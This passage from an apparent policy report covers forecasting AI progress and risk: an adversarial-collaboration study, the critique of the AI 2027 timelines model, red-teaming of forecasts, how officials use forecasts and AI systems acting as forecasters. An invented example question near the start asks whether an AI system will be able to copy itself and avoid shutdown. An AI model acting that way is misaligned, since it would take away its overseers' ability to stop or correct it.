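The organisers test whether a question is decisive by asking each person how likely a "yes" is, and what risk of catastrophe they would give after a "yes" and after a "no". In an example on the institute's page of data and code, *adversarial collab*, Eve puts the risk from AI at 3 percent and the chance that a cyberattack will kill or injure at least a hundred people before 2030 at 15 percent. She would still say 3 percent after such an attack, so the question is no use for learning about her view of AI risk, however important the attack itself would be.

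Here is an invented example of a more useful question, such as whether an independent tester will find by 2030 that an AI system can copy itself and avoid being shut down:

| | Chance of "yes" | Risk now | Risk after "yes" | Risk after "no" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worried person | 40% | 20% | 29% | 14% |
| Unworried person | 10% | 1% | 5.5% | 0.5% |

The worried person expects their forecast to move by 0.4 × 9 + 0.6 × 6 = 7.2 percentage points, up or down, while the unworried person expects theirs to move by 0.9 points. The size of the expected move is a simple measure of how much the question matters to each of them.

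A question can matter to both people without bringing their views much closer. They are now 19 points apart. A "yes" would widen the gap to 23.5 points, because the worried person would move further than the other, and a "no" would narrow it to 13.5. If the true chance of a "yes" is 25 percent, halfway between their forecasts of a "yes", the average gap afterwards would be 16 points, 3 fewer than now.

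It can do this only because they disagree about the answer. Each person's current estimate is the average of their estimates after a "yes" and after a "no", weighted by how likely they think each answer is. If both gave "yes" the same probability and that probability was right, neither estimate would change on average, and the expected gap would still be 19 points, unless an answer could make the unworried person the more worried of the two.

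This helps explain why the institute expected the answer to one of the best questions the participants found to close only about 1 of the roughly 20 points between the groups. The two camps in the 2022 tournament had largely agreed about shorter-run developments, and when people expect the same things to happen by 2030, events up to then will seldom narrow their disagreement about the longer run.

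The groups were closer on the broader question of whether AI would have severe effects, such as extinction, a large fall in population or very low well-being, within the next thousand years. The unworried group put the chance at 30 percent and the worried group at 40 percent. Much of their disagreement therefore seems to be about how soon and how completely things could go wrong. This is useful to officials because policies against a slow decline could appeal to both groups.

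The study cannot show which group is right. It was small, and because the worried participants were also the experts, it cannot separate the effect of knowing more about AI from whatever made them choose the field. But it gives governments a reason not to delay decisions in the hope that the experts will agree by 2030.

### Outsiders check the AI 2027 model

*AI 2027* received a much more detailed examination, although nobody planned it as a red-team exercise. The scenario's dates were supported by a computer model of when AI would become a "superhuman coder", able to do any programming task that the best engineer at a leading AI company can do, but much faster and more cheaply. In June 2025 the blogger titotal, a computational physicist who says he is no expert on AI, went through the model's code and published the results in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*.

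His main target was the assumed growth of the task horizon. In the simpler version of the model, the horizon at 80 percent success starts at 15 minutes and first doubles in 4.5 months. The forecasters gave roughly 40 percent probability to a curve on which each doubling takes 10 percent less time than the one before. The time needed for n doublings is then

4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9^(n−1)) = 45 × (1 − 0.9^n) months

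However large n becomes, this never exceeds 45 months, so the curve reaches an infinite task horizon in less than four years. The two main forecasters disagreed widely about the horizon a superhuman coder would need. One said a month and a half of human work, and Eli Lifland said ten years. The table shows how little this matters on the accelerating curve, before the model's other adjustments and counting 167 working hours to a month:

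| Horizon needed | Doublings from 15 minutes | Every doubling takes 4.5 months | Each doubling is 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 months | 10 | 45 months | 29 months |
| 10 years | 16.3 | 73 months | 37 months |
| Infinite | no limit | never | 45 months |

The model's starting point also has little effect on its forecast. When a Reddit user changed the starting point from 15 minutes to 15 billionths of a second, the model's most likely date for a superhuman coder was still in 2026.

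titotal also ran the model backwards. It included a factor for how much AI speeds up AI research, which was about 1.1 at the start and rose to 8.5 with the arrival of a superhuman coder. Extended back to 2022, the factor fell to about 0.6, as if AI had then been making research slower than it would have been with no AI at all. The AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* traces this to a programming error. Halfway to the superhuman coder, the code set the factor at √(1.1 × 8.5), or 3.06. The authors had meant to apply that calculation only to the part above 1, which gives 1 + √(0.1 × 7.5), or 1.87. Correcting this error alone delayed the median date by nine months.

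One of the authors' arguments for accelerating progress supported the opposite conclusion. They noted that companies used to wait about seven months before releasing a finished model and now waited about one. If a company finishes two models 24 months apart and releases the first after seven months and the second after one, the releases are only 18 months apart, so progress looks faster than it was. Lifland agreed to remove the argument.

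Other problems concerned presentation. For the authors' preferred version of the model, the forecasters entered their own estimates of when AI would master the RE-Bench test. They had looked at a curve fitted to scores on the test, and the model appeared to use it, but the simulation did not. A widely shared graph of the task horizon had not come from the model either.

### What changed in the forecast

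The AI Futures Project paid $500 each to titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson. The critics' corrections, along with a few of the authors' own, moved the median date in the simpler version, using Lifland's estimates, from August 2027 to November 2029. The probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55 percent to about 30 percent. The authors also added a notice that the forecast relied substantially on intuitive judgment.

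They kept the accelerating curve, and Lifland now thinks it deserved more than the 45 percent he originally assigned. He argues that an AI much more capable than people could complete a task of any length that people can, so its horizon would be infinite. To reach infinity with finite computing power, the horizon's growth has to accelerate at some point. He also thinks AI should go from thousand-year tasks to two-thousand-year tasks faster than it went from one minute to two, because very long tasks require much the same skills. titotal doubts this, because AI systems learn from examples and there are far fewer examples of very long projects. The authors reply to the Reddit user's test by saying that anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling time, since a less capable AI would be at an earlier and slower part of the curve.

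That reply is reasonable, but no one could tell from the data which curve was right. titotal drew six defensible curves for the 11 data points then available. Depending on the curve and the required horizon, a superhuman coder would arrive between 2026 and 2035, or never. The critics showed that the model contained errors and that its dates depended heavily on judgment, but not that early dates were wrong.

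The two sides also disagreed about whether to publish such a model. titotal objected to people basing life decisions on what he called a shoddy toy model. Lifland replied that people cannot avoid relying on some forecast, because someone who starts law school without thinking about AGI is in effect assuming that it is far away. Both sides recommended plans that would work under a wide range of arrival dates for AGI.

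Newspapers later exaggerated how much the authors had changed their minds. According to the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, several compared the old most likely year with a new median. When a forecast allows for very late dates, its median can be years later than its most likely year, so this comparison can show a delay even if the forecast hasn't changed.

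### How to set up a red team for AI forecasts

Reviewers should be independent of the AI companies and of groups that campaign about AI. Sarma and colleagues recommend that forecasting institutions be independent of the organisations whose futures they predict, and that universities, governments and civil society all build the capacity to test influential models. Complete independence is hard to achieve. Language models from three of the leading AI companies drafted most of Sarma and colleagues' own report. Excluding everyone with a stake would also exclude many of the people who know most. A red team could take evidence from company researchers and campaigners but leave the judgments to independent reviewers. It should also have its own budget. The AI Futures Project deserves credit for paying its critics, but it chose which criticisms to pay for.

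The red team also needs the code, the data and a list of every number that someone chose by judgment. titotal could examine the model because its authors had published the code, which was only about 300 lines long. He might never have learned from the written description alone that the simulation left out the fitted RE-Bench curve. More than one person should examine the model. One blogger had already run the code and set the probability of the accelerating curve to roughly zero because the curve looked suspicious, but missed many of the problems titotal found (*The practical value of flawed models*).

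Critics of AI companies' forecasts usually have less detail to examine. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* first had to define Anthropic's prediction precisely enough for events to prove it right or wrong.

To avoid repeating Team B's mistake, organisers should choose members with a range of views. They could ask candidates for forecasts in advance and choose some who expect AGI early, some late and some in between. Moynihan warned that people who dislike a panel's findings will always call it unrepresentative. Recorded forecasts would let outsiders check that complaint. Organisers should also match the two sides in seniority, so that a junior analyst does not have to defend an agency's estimate against a famous professor.

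Critics' claims need checking too. titotal wrongly stated that one of the model's inputs was missing from its written description, and withdrew the claim after the authors objected. A referee could record how many of a critic's reported errors are real, which would discourage long lists of weak objections.

Critics should also make forecasts. Wallop complained that the Senate committee had judged Team B's procedures without asking whose estimates were correct. The committee could hardly have settled in 1978 what Soviet leaders intended, but it could have asked both sides for predictions about the next few years. titotal endorsed none of his six curves and declined to propose a model of his own, so he has no forecast to compare with the one he criticised. Redwood's writer gave Anthropic's prediction, as he had defined it, about a 6 percent chance of coming true. His Brier score will be 0.004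 if the prediction fails and 0.88 if it comes true.

A critic can be right about the errors in a forecast and still make a worse one. Correcting the AI 2027 model moved its median date more than two years later, but new evidence on how much AI speeds up research has since led its authors to expect rapid progress in 2027 after all. A referee should therefore record separately whether the errors were real and whose forecasts were more accurate.

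## How officials use forecasts, and methods redesigned for AI

Even a forecast that survives a red team can have no effect if officials don't read it. About 4,300 people entered some 190,000 forecasts on the US agencies' internal prediction market, which compared well with the agencies' written reports. Yet one interviewee in *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis* (Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz, 2022) estimated that analysts had cited the market in only 10 to 20 finished reports during its whole existence. None of the interviewees knew of any attempt to include prediction poll results in a finished report.

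The market also lacked a long-term owner. The National Intelligence Council took it over and then handed it back to IARPA, whose leaders decided that running a permanent service was not a research agency's job. The market's funding ran out in 2020.

### Why analysts ignored the market

Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz interviewed 25 intelligence and national security professionals who had firsthand knowledge of the market or IARPA's tournament. They had worked in government for a median of 12 years, in jobs ranging from regional analyst to national security adviser. The researchers started with five possible explanations drawn from earlier work on new technology, risk communication and bureaucracies.

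| Possible explanation | Interviewees whose answers supported it |
|---|---|
| Bureaucratic politics: using crowd forecasts does nothing for an analyst's career, and no office is responsible for them | 60% |
| Lack of interest: officials do not find numerical probabilities useful | 56% |
| Perceived efficacy: analysts and officials do not know how accurate the forecasts are | 48% |
| Ease of use: the platforms take too much time or effort | 8% |
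| Lack of transparency: people distrust a number when they cannot follow the reasoning | 8% |

Some interviewees thought analysts saw the market as a threat because it gave a junior analyst's opinion the same standing as a senior one's and kept a record of who had been wrong. Others said officials did not know what to do with a probability, and one complained that the platforms made analysis "more accurate rather than more useful". A former analyst had assumed the market's users were "people who were bored in the IC who did not have an actual job", and had never realised that it was any good.

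These percentages reflect what came to mind, which may differ from what mattered most. They come from answers to a question about how to turn new forecasting projects into permanent programmes, which tends to lead people to talk about offices and budgets. The researchers also counted an answer towards an explanation if even one of them thought it fitted. Usability problems may have seemed minor only because so few analysts had tried to use the forecasts. Although hardly anyone named transparency as an obstacle, most people who answered a later question about presenting crowd forecasts wanted an explanation of the method.

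Most interviewees who blamed a lack of interest thought that one senior champion could overcome it. For example, if the president's daily briefing included crowd forecasts, other offices would want theirs included too. Sixty percent of interviewees supported a rule requiring analysts to mention relevant crowd forecasts and explain any disagreement with them. Opponents feared that analysts would treat this as a formality.

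A rule like this would work much better for short-range questions, such as whether a foreign company will release a model by June, than for questions about the arrival of AGI.

### Proposals for the agencies

Horowitz also co-wrote a set of recommendations for Perry World House. Ciocca, Horowitz and Rosen (2022), in *A Roadmap to Implementing Probabilistic Forecasting Methods*, drew on interviews with officials and analysts, so their conclusions are not fully independent of the interview study. Besides preferring prediction polls to markets, they advised the agencies to:

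- state likelihood in explicit percentages;
- run both a classified and an unclassified platform, possibly open to allies;
- put it in a central office, such as ODNI;
- give readers context for each combined forecast;
- write probabilities and forecasts into the official guidelines for analysts.

The recommendations about a central office and official guidelines address the bureaucratic problem most directly, but none of them ensures that a senior official will ask for a forecast. Ciocca and colleagues still had some reason for optimism. They considered Cosmic Bazaar, a British government platform, a success, and the National Intelligence Council was developing a new American platform called INFER.

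INFER has since changed hands. According to the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *RAND's 2024 Forecasting Impact Overview* (2024), RAND and the company Cultivate Labs agreed to rebrand INFER in February 2024, and RAND launched its own forecasting programme that September. INFER lists the intelligence agencies and the Departments of Defense and State among the organisations it supports. This list shows the forecasts have government customers, but not whether those customers act on them.

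Officials can make forecasts more useful by helping to write the questions. *Collaborative Intelligence*, a Federation of American Scientists policy memo, proposes this and criticises IARPA's tournaments for favouring questions that were easy to write and settle over questions that mattered to policy. It also recommends reviewing how forecasts influenced decisions and how those decisions turned out. Such reviews could begin to show whether numerical forecasts lead to better decisions, which the Defense Intelligence Agency's 1976 survey lacked the evidence to show.

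Stebbins and colleagues propose a smaller change. They present forecasting as a supporting discipline that analysts can add to scenario planning, red-team analysis and the other techniques they already use. An analyst might attach probabilities to the assumptions behind a scenario without trading on a separate platform. This should provoke less resistance than a market where rank carries no weight. But the evidence for the existing techniques is mixed, and adding a probability will not fix a poor analysis, though it would let someone score the result.

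The least disruptive approach, which fp21's *Forecasting in Policymaking* calls the analytical model, is to publish forecasts and hope that officials look at them. The intelligence market's history suggests that officials often don't look.

### From a scenario to a question

In 2026 RAND and Metaculus proposed a more ambitious combination called integrated strategic forecasting. It uses scenarios to choose questions for a crowd of forecasters, then uses the crowd's probabilities to update the scenarios. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Issue Decomposition* describes a similar, earlier process that Cultivate Labs based on techniques from US intelligence.

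Suppose a labour ministry must decide whether to expand unemployment insurance and retraining before AI displaces large numbers of office clerks. (All figures in this example are invented.) The project's managers, subject experts and the officials who will make the decision first meet to agree on the scope, the deadline and who will use the results. The ministry chooses to forecast whether the country will have at least a fifth fewer clerical jobs by the end of 2031 than in 2026. Forecasters give a decline that large a 20 percent chance.

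The team then writes scenarios in the usual way. In one, AI agents quickly replace clerks. In another, firms adopt agents but keep their staff to handle more work. In a third, firms withdraw the agents because of expensive mistakes.

Next, the team identifies the drivers that separate one scenario from another and divides each into narrower subdrivers. It also looks for signals, which are early signs that a driver is moving in a particular direction. Someone then turns each signal into a question with resolution criteria.

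| Driver | Subdriver | Signal | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| What agents can do | Reliability | Agents finish routine office work without correction | By the end of 2027, will a named independent tester report a success rate of 95% on a fixed set of office tasks? |
| How firms organise work | Hiring | Employers stop replacing clerks who leave | In 2028, will official figures show clerical vacancies at least 40% below their 2026 average? |
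| What the law allows | Human approval | Parliament restricts unsupervised agents | By mid-2028, will a law require a person to approve agents' decisions about customers? |

The team maps each question to its signal and driver and prioritizes the most informative ones. Forecasters then enter probabilities and reasons, and the team uses both to revise the scenarios. If the forecast probability of a collapse in vacancies rises from 30 to 50 percent, the ministry should spend more time planning for rapid replacement. If a question resolves in a way few people expected, the team checks which assumption was wrong. It briefs ministers in time for the budget and then repeats the process.

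The weak point is linking a signal back to a scenario. As with other short-term milestones, someone still has to judge how much to infer about jobs in 2031 from a fall in vacancies. Some drivers, such as how far managers trust an agent, may never be turned into good forecasting questions. A team that keeps only what it can measure will repeat a mistake that one of Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz's interviewees criticised in the earlier platforms.

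### Choosing an indicator

The ministry cannot follow every signal closely, so it needs to know which would teach it most. Suppose forecasters think that vacancies have a 30 percent chance of falling by 40 percent, and that if this happens, the chance of the large fall in jobs rises from 20 to 50 percent. These figures determine how much the estimate should drop if vacancies hold up, as a count of 100 equally likely futures shows:

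| | Large fall in jobs | No large fall in jobs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vacancies fall by 40% | 15 | 15 | 30 |
| They do not | 5 | 65 | 70 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

Jobs fall sharply in 15 of the 30 futures where vacancies collapse, or 50 percent, and in 5 of the other 70, or about 7 percent. The overall chance is therefore 20 percent. If a forecaster gave 50 percent for the first case and 15 percent for the second, the estimates would be inconsistent with that figure, because they imply an overall chance of about 26 percent.

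One way to measure the indicator's value is by how much it should improve the Brier score. A well-calibrated forecaster who gives an event a probability p expects a score of p(1 − p). Before learning anything about vacancies, that is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. Afterwards, the expected score is

0.3 × (0.5 × 0.5) + 0.7 × (0.07 × 0.93) ≈ 0.12

The indicator therefore removes about a quarter of the expected error.

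By contrast, the ministry would learn almost nothing from a question about whether an AI model will set a new record on a famous mathematics test by June, though the question may attract far more forecasters and news coverage. Suppose a new record also has a 30 percent chance, but would raise the chance of the large fall in jobs only to 22 percent, and no record would lower it to about 19. Learning the answer would then remove about 0.1 percent of the expected error.

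An event that would change the estimate a lot can also be a poor indicator if it is too unlikely. If an event has a 1 percent chance of happening and would raise the estimate to 90 percent, watching for it removes only about 3 percent of the expected error. In 99 cases out of 100, the ministry learns only that the event did not happen.

In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) tested whether interviews could produce more informative questions than forecasting platforms do. They asked 21 experts and 3 superforecasters which events would most change their estimates of the risk that AI will cause human extinction by 2100, and wrote 75 questions from the answers. Eight superforecasters then gave the probability of each event and said how it would change their own estimates of the risk.

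Questions that came from the interviews and resolved by 2030 were on average nine times as informative as the most popular AI questions from two forecasting platforms. The most informative, about AI causing large-scale deaths and governments responding ineffectively, would remove an average of 6.3 percent of the forecasters' uncertainty, compared with 0.28 percent for the best platform question. A question about "human-machine intelligence parity" would remove 0.14 percent, which fits Narayanan and Kapoor's complaint that exam results are too weak a test to guide policy.

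This is good evidence that popularity is a poor way to choose indicators, but weaker evidence that these indicators are the right ones. Only eight people judged the questions, they made some of their forecasts in under a minute, and nobody yet knows whether they will change their minds as they predicted. Even the best question removes less than 7 percent of their uncertainty. Experts and superforecasters also seemed to want different evidence. Both valued questions about concrete harm, but experts cared more than superforecasters did about whether developers had made advanced AI safe, so a ministry that consulted only one group might choose the wrong indicators.

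An additional indicator helps only if it provides separate evidence. In the table of 100 futures, vacancies collapse in 15 of the 20 futures with a large fall in jobs (75 percent) and in 15 of the other 80 (about 19 percent), so a collapse is four times as likely in futures with a large fall. A second, independent indicator of the same strength would raise the estimated probability of a large fall from 50 to 80 percent. If the second indicator is a survey in which the same employers report the same vacancies, the estimate should stay at 50 percent.

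### When information is worth paying for

An indicator can improve a forecast without improving a decision. Suppose a large fall in jobs would cost the country $10 billion if the ministry were unprepared. A support scheme would cost $3 billion and prevent the whole loss, so it is worth building if the chance of the fall is above 30 percent. At 20 percent, the ministry does better to wait, because the average loss would be $2 billion, which is less than the cost of the scheme.

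If the ministry can watch vacancies first, it will build the scheme in the 30 percent of cases where they collapse, and otherwise accept the remaining risk. The average cost is then

0.3 × $3 billion + 0.7 × 0.07 × $10 billion ≈ $1.4 billion

The indicator is worth about $600 million, which would pay for a great deal of forecasting. The mathematics record is worth nothing to the ministry, because neither 22 nor 19 percent is high enough to justify the scheme. One interviewee told Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz that most important foreign policy choices do not depend on whether a chance is 20 or 40 percent. That may often be true, but it depends on the costs. In this case, the scheme is justified at 40 percent but not at 20.

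The calculation assumes that the ministry still has time to act. If it starts the scheme only after vacancies collapse and prevents just half of the damage, the scheme will cost $3 billion and save an average of $2.5 billion, so the ministry would do nothing whatever the indicator showed. For AI, where experts disagree about whether change will take years or decades, a slightly weaker indicator that comes a year earlier may be much more useful.

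### Forecasts that depend on a policy

Officials also want to know what they can change. Sarma and colleagues recommend building forecasts around conditional questions, such as how AI progress would differ under a different investment or diplomatic strategy. A typical question would be, "If parliament adopts a wage subsidy for clerks by 2028, will clerical jobs fall by a fifth by the end of 2031?"

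A correct answer can still give a false impression of what the policy does. Suppose the main uncertainty is whether AI progress will be fast or slow, and the subsidy reduces the risk by a fifth either way.

| | Fast progress | Slow progress |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of this pace | 40% | 60% |
| Chance that parliament adopts the subsidy | 70% | 10% |
| Risk of a large fall in jobs without it | 50% | 5% |
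| Risk with it | 40% | 4% |

Parliament will adopt the subsidy in 34 percent of cases (0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.1), and most of these involve fast progress. An accurate forecaster would therefore give a 34 percent risk if parliament adopts the subsidy and a 13 percent risk if it does not. Adopting the subsidy regardless of the pace of AI would lower the risk from 23 to 18 percent, but an official who compared the forecasts of 34 and 13 percent might conclude that the subsidy destroys jobs.

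The forecasts are misleading as advice because fast AI progress leads to both the subsidy and job losses. Organisers can avoid this in principle by telling forecasters to assume that the policy starts at once, as in the COVID-19 study described earlier. They can also ask for separate forecasts under fast and slow progress. However, both remedies depend on the forecasters' understanding of how the policy works, which the official outcome won't fully test. IARPA considered such problems important enough to run a programme from 2017 to 2021 on counterfactual forecasting, which estimates what would have happened in other circumstances.

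The ministry could get better evidence from a trial in which it offers the subsidy in randomly chosen regions, after asking forecasters how employment would change in regions with and without it. Because the regions would be chosen at random, the difference in employment between the two groups would show the subsidy's effect and which forecasters had predicted it well. Governments can run such trials on job subsidies much more easily than on an international treaty to slow AI development.

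Indicators have the same limitation. An indicator can be useful without causing the outcome, and McCaslin and colleagues did not require it to. For example, a collapse in vacancies may predict job losses because both result from better AI agents. If the government made firms advertise more vacancies, it would make the indicator useless without saving any jobs.

### Triggers for reassessment

Sarma and colleagues recommend agreeing in advance on events that should make a government reconsider its plans, because officials who wait until an indicator appears to decide what it means will be tempted to explain it away. Their two examples are AI systems completing several-week software projects on their own and AI substantially automating more than half of AI research. If either happened, the government should revise plans that assume AGI is a long way off.

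They also warn against letting such events automatically trigger a response. AI systems have passed professional exams and mastered tests whose designers expected them to last for years, but governments did not change policy dramatically after any single result. Officials may have ignored good warnings, or the results may have been poor indicators of practical effects. In either case, a threshold that looks decisive when written may seem less important by the time a system crosses it.

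A sensible compromise is to make the meeting automatic and leave the response open. The labour ministry could agree that if vacancies fall by 40 percent, ministers will meet within 30 days to consider the support scheme and will publish their reasons if they decide against it. Officials would have to name the statistic and the person who calls the meeting, and set a rule for near misses, since a fall of 39 percent is almost as alarming as one of 40.

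The ministry could also act before the official vacancy figures come out. The scheme becomes worth its cost when the overall risk reaches 30 percent, which happens once the forecast probability of a collapse in vacancies reaches about 53 percent (0.53 × 50 + 0.47 × 7 ≈ 30). Acting on that forecast could give the ministry several extra months. But people who want the scheme would then have a reason to push the forecast up, so the ministry should get it from forecasters with nothing to gain.

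Different policies need different triggers. According to Sarma and colleagues, governments should respond to dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone design a pathogen, as soon as testers find them and before companies release the model. Policies on employment can wait for evidence of lost jobs or changing wages, but governments need to build the capacity to respond in advance, because setting up insurance and training programmes can take years of legislation and administration. Support for research should continue regardless of the forecasts, since stopping and restarting it is expensive.

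Sarma and colleagues note that the trigger about automated research also depends on data that AI companies may be reluctant to disclose because of competition and fear of regulation. Before a government uses this trigger, it needs an agreement about who will measure the share of research that is automated, and how.

### AI systems as forecasters

A map with dozens of questions needs constant updating, and few people have time to do it. An AI system can read the day's news and revise every forecast overnight. *When Should Forecasting Agents Reason?* (2026) describes one such system, AIA Forecaster, which searches for information, uses a supervising step to combine several forecasts, and then adjusts the result for calibration.

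The usual comparison with people comes from ForecastBench, which scores AI models, the public and expert forecasters on questions whose answers nobody knows yet. *Foresight Arena* (2026) gives these Brier scores from its 2024 results:

| Forecaster | Average Brier score |
|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.096 |
| General public | 0.121 |
| Best AI model, shown the crowd's forecast | 0.122 |
| Best AI model, not shown it | 0.136 |

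The best model roughly matched the public, and only when it was given the crowd's forecast. But these scores are too old to show whether current systems still trail superforecasters. Newer models have since been tested on the same benchmark. *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026) compares GPT-5.5 and several others on 229 ForecastBench questions that had resolved by 16 September 2026, and on 126 market questions from the six days up to 5 September.

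Even a few hundred questions may not separate two good forecasters. If the difference between their scores typically varies by 0.15 from one question to the next, the margin of error on the average difference is about 0.02 with 229 questions and 0.026 with 126. The 0.026 margin is as large as the gap between the scores of superforecasters and the public in 2024.

Researchers can test a forecasting system on far more questions by choosing a past date and letting the system read only what had been published by then. *Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents* (Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues, 2026) did this with 1,417 questions and a fixed collection of 15 million documents. The researchers built a forecaster whose Brier score was 0.011 better than any single leading AI agent's. It differed mainly in its more thorough analysis of its own blind spots and of rare, extreme events. The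 risk in such tests is that a model's training data may have included the answer, even if the documents do not.

Liptay and colleagues also had expert human forecasters examine the agents' reasoning. The most common serious failures were misjudging what political and business leaders wanted, whether they would carry out their stated plans, and how institutions work. This is discouraging for AI policy, where many questions depend on these judgments. A system that takes a company's announced release date or a minister's promise of a new law too literally will make the same error many times.

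*Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026) points out that a good average score can also hide overconfidence. If an AI system gave 20 percent to events that happen 35 percent of the time, the labour ministry would put off a scheme that it ought to build. Before relying on the system, the ministry should check the system's calibration near 30 percent, the level that matters for its decision.

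Frequent updating is an advantage, since updating was the best behavioural predictor of accuracy among the Good Judgment Project's volunteers. *FutureSim* (2026) tests updating directly by giving agents news and feedback from resolved questions as a simulated calendar advances, and letting them choose when to revise their forecasts. But a system that revises its forecast every hour may react to rumours, so the ministry should score the updates as well as the final forecasts.

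Running the same AI system a hundred times is not equivalent to asking a crowd of forecasters, because the copies have the same training and will often make the same mistakes. Systems from different companies probably share some of these mistakes too, since they learn from much of the same text. A government would also need an independent check if it used a company's model to predict the effects of that company's products, for the same reason that it would not let the company write its own risk assessment.

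For now, AI systems seem better suited to updating the short-range signals than to forecasting the long-range outcome. In the example, a system could revise the 30 percent estimate for a collapse in vacancies every morning, and by the end of 2028 the ministry would know how good the system's forecasts had been. The ministry should also keep a few skilled people forecasting vacancies without seeing the system's numbers, so that it can compare their forecasts with the system's.
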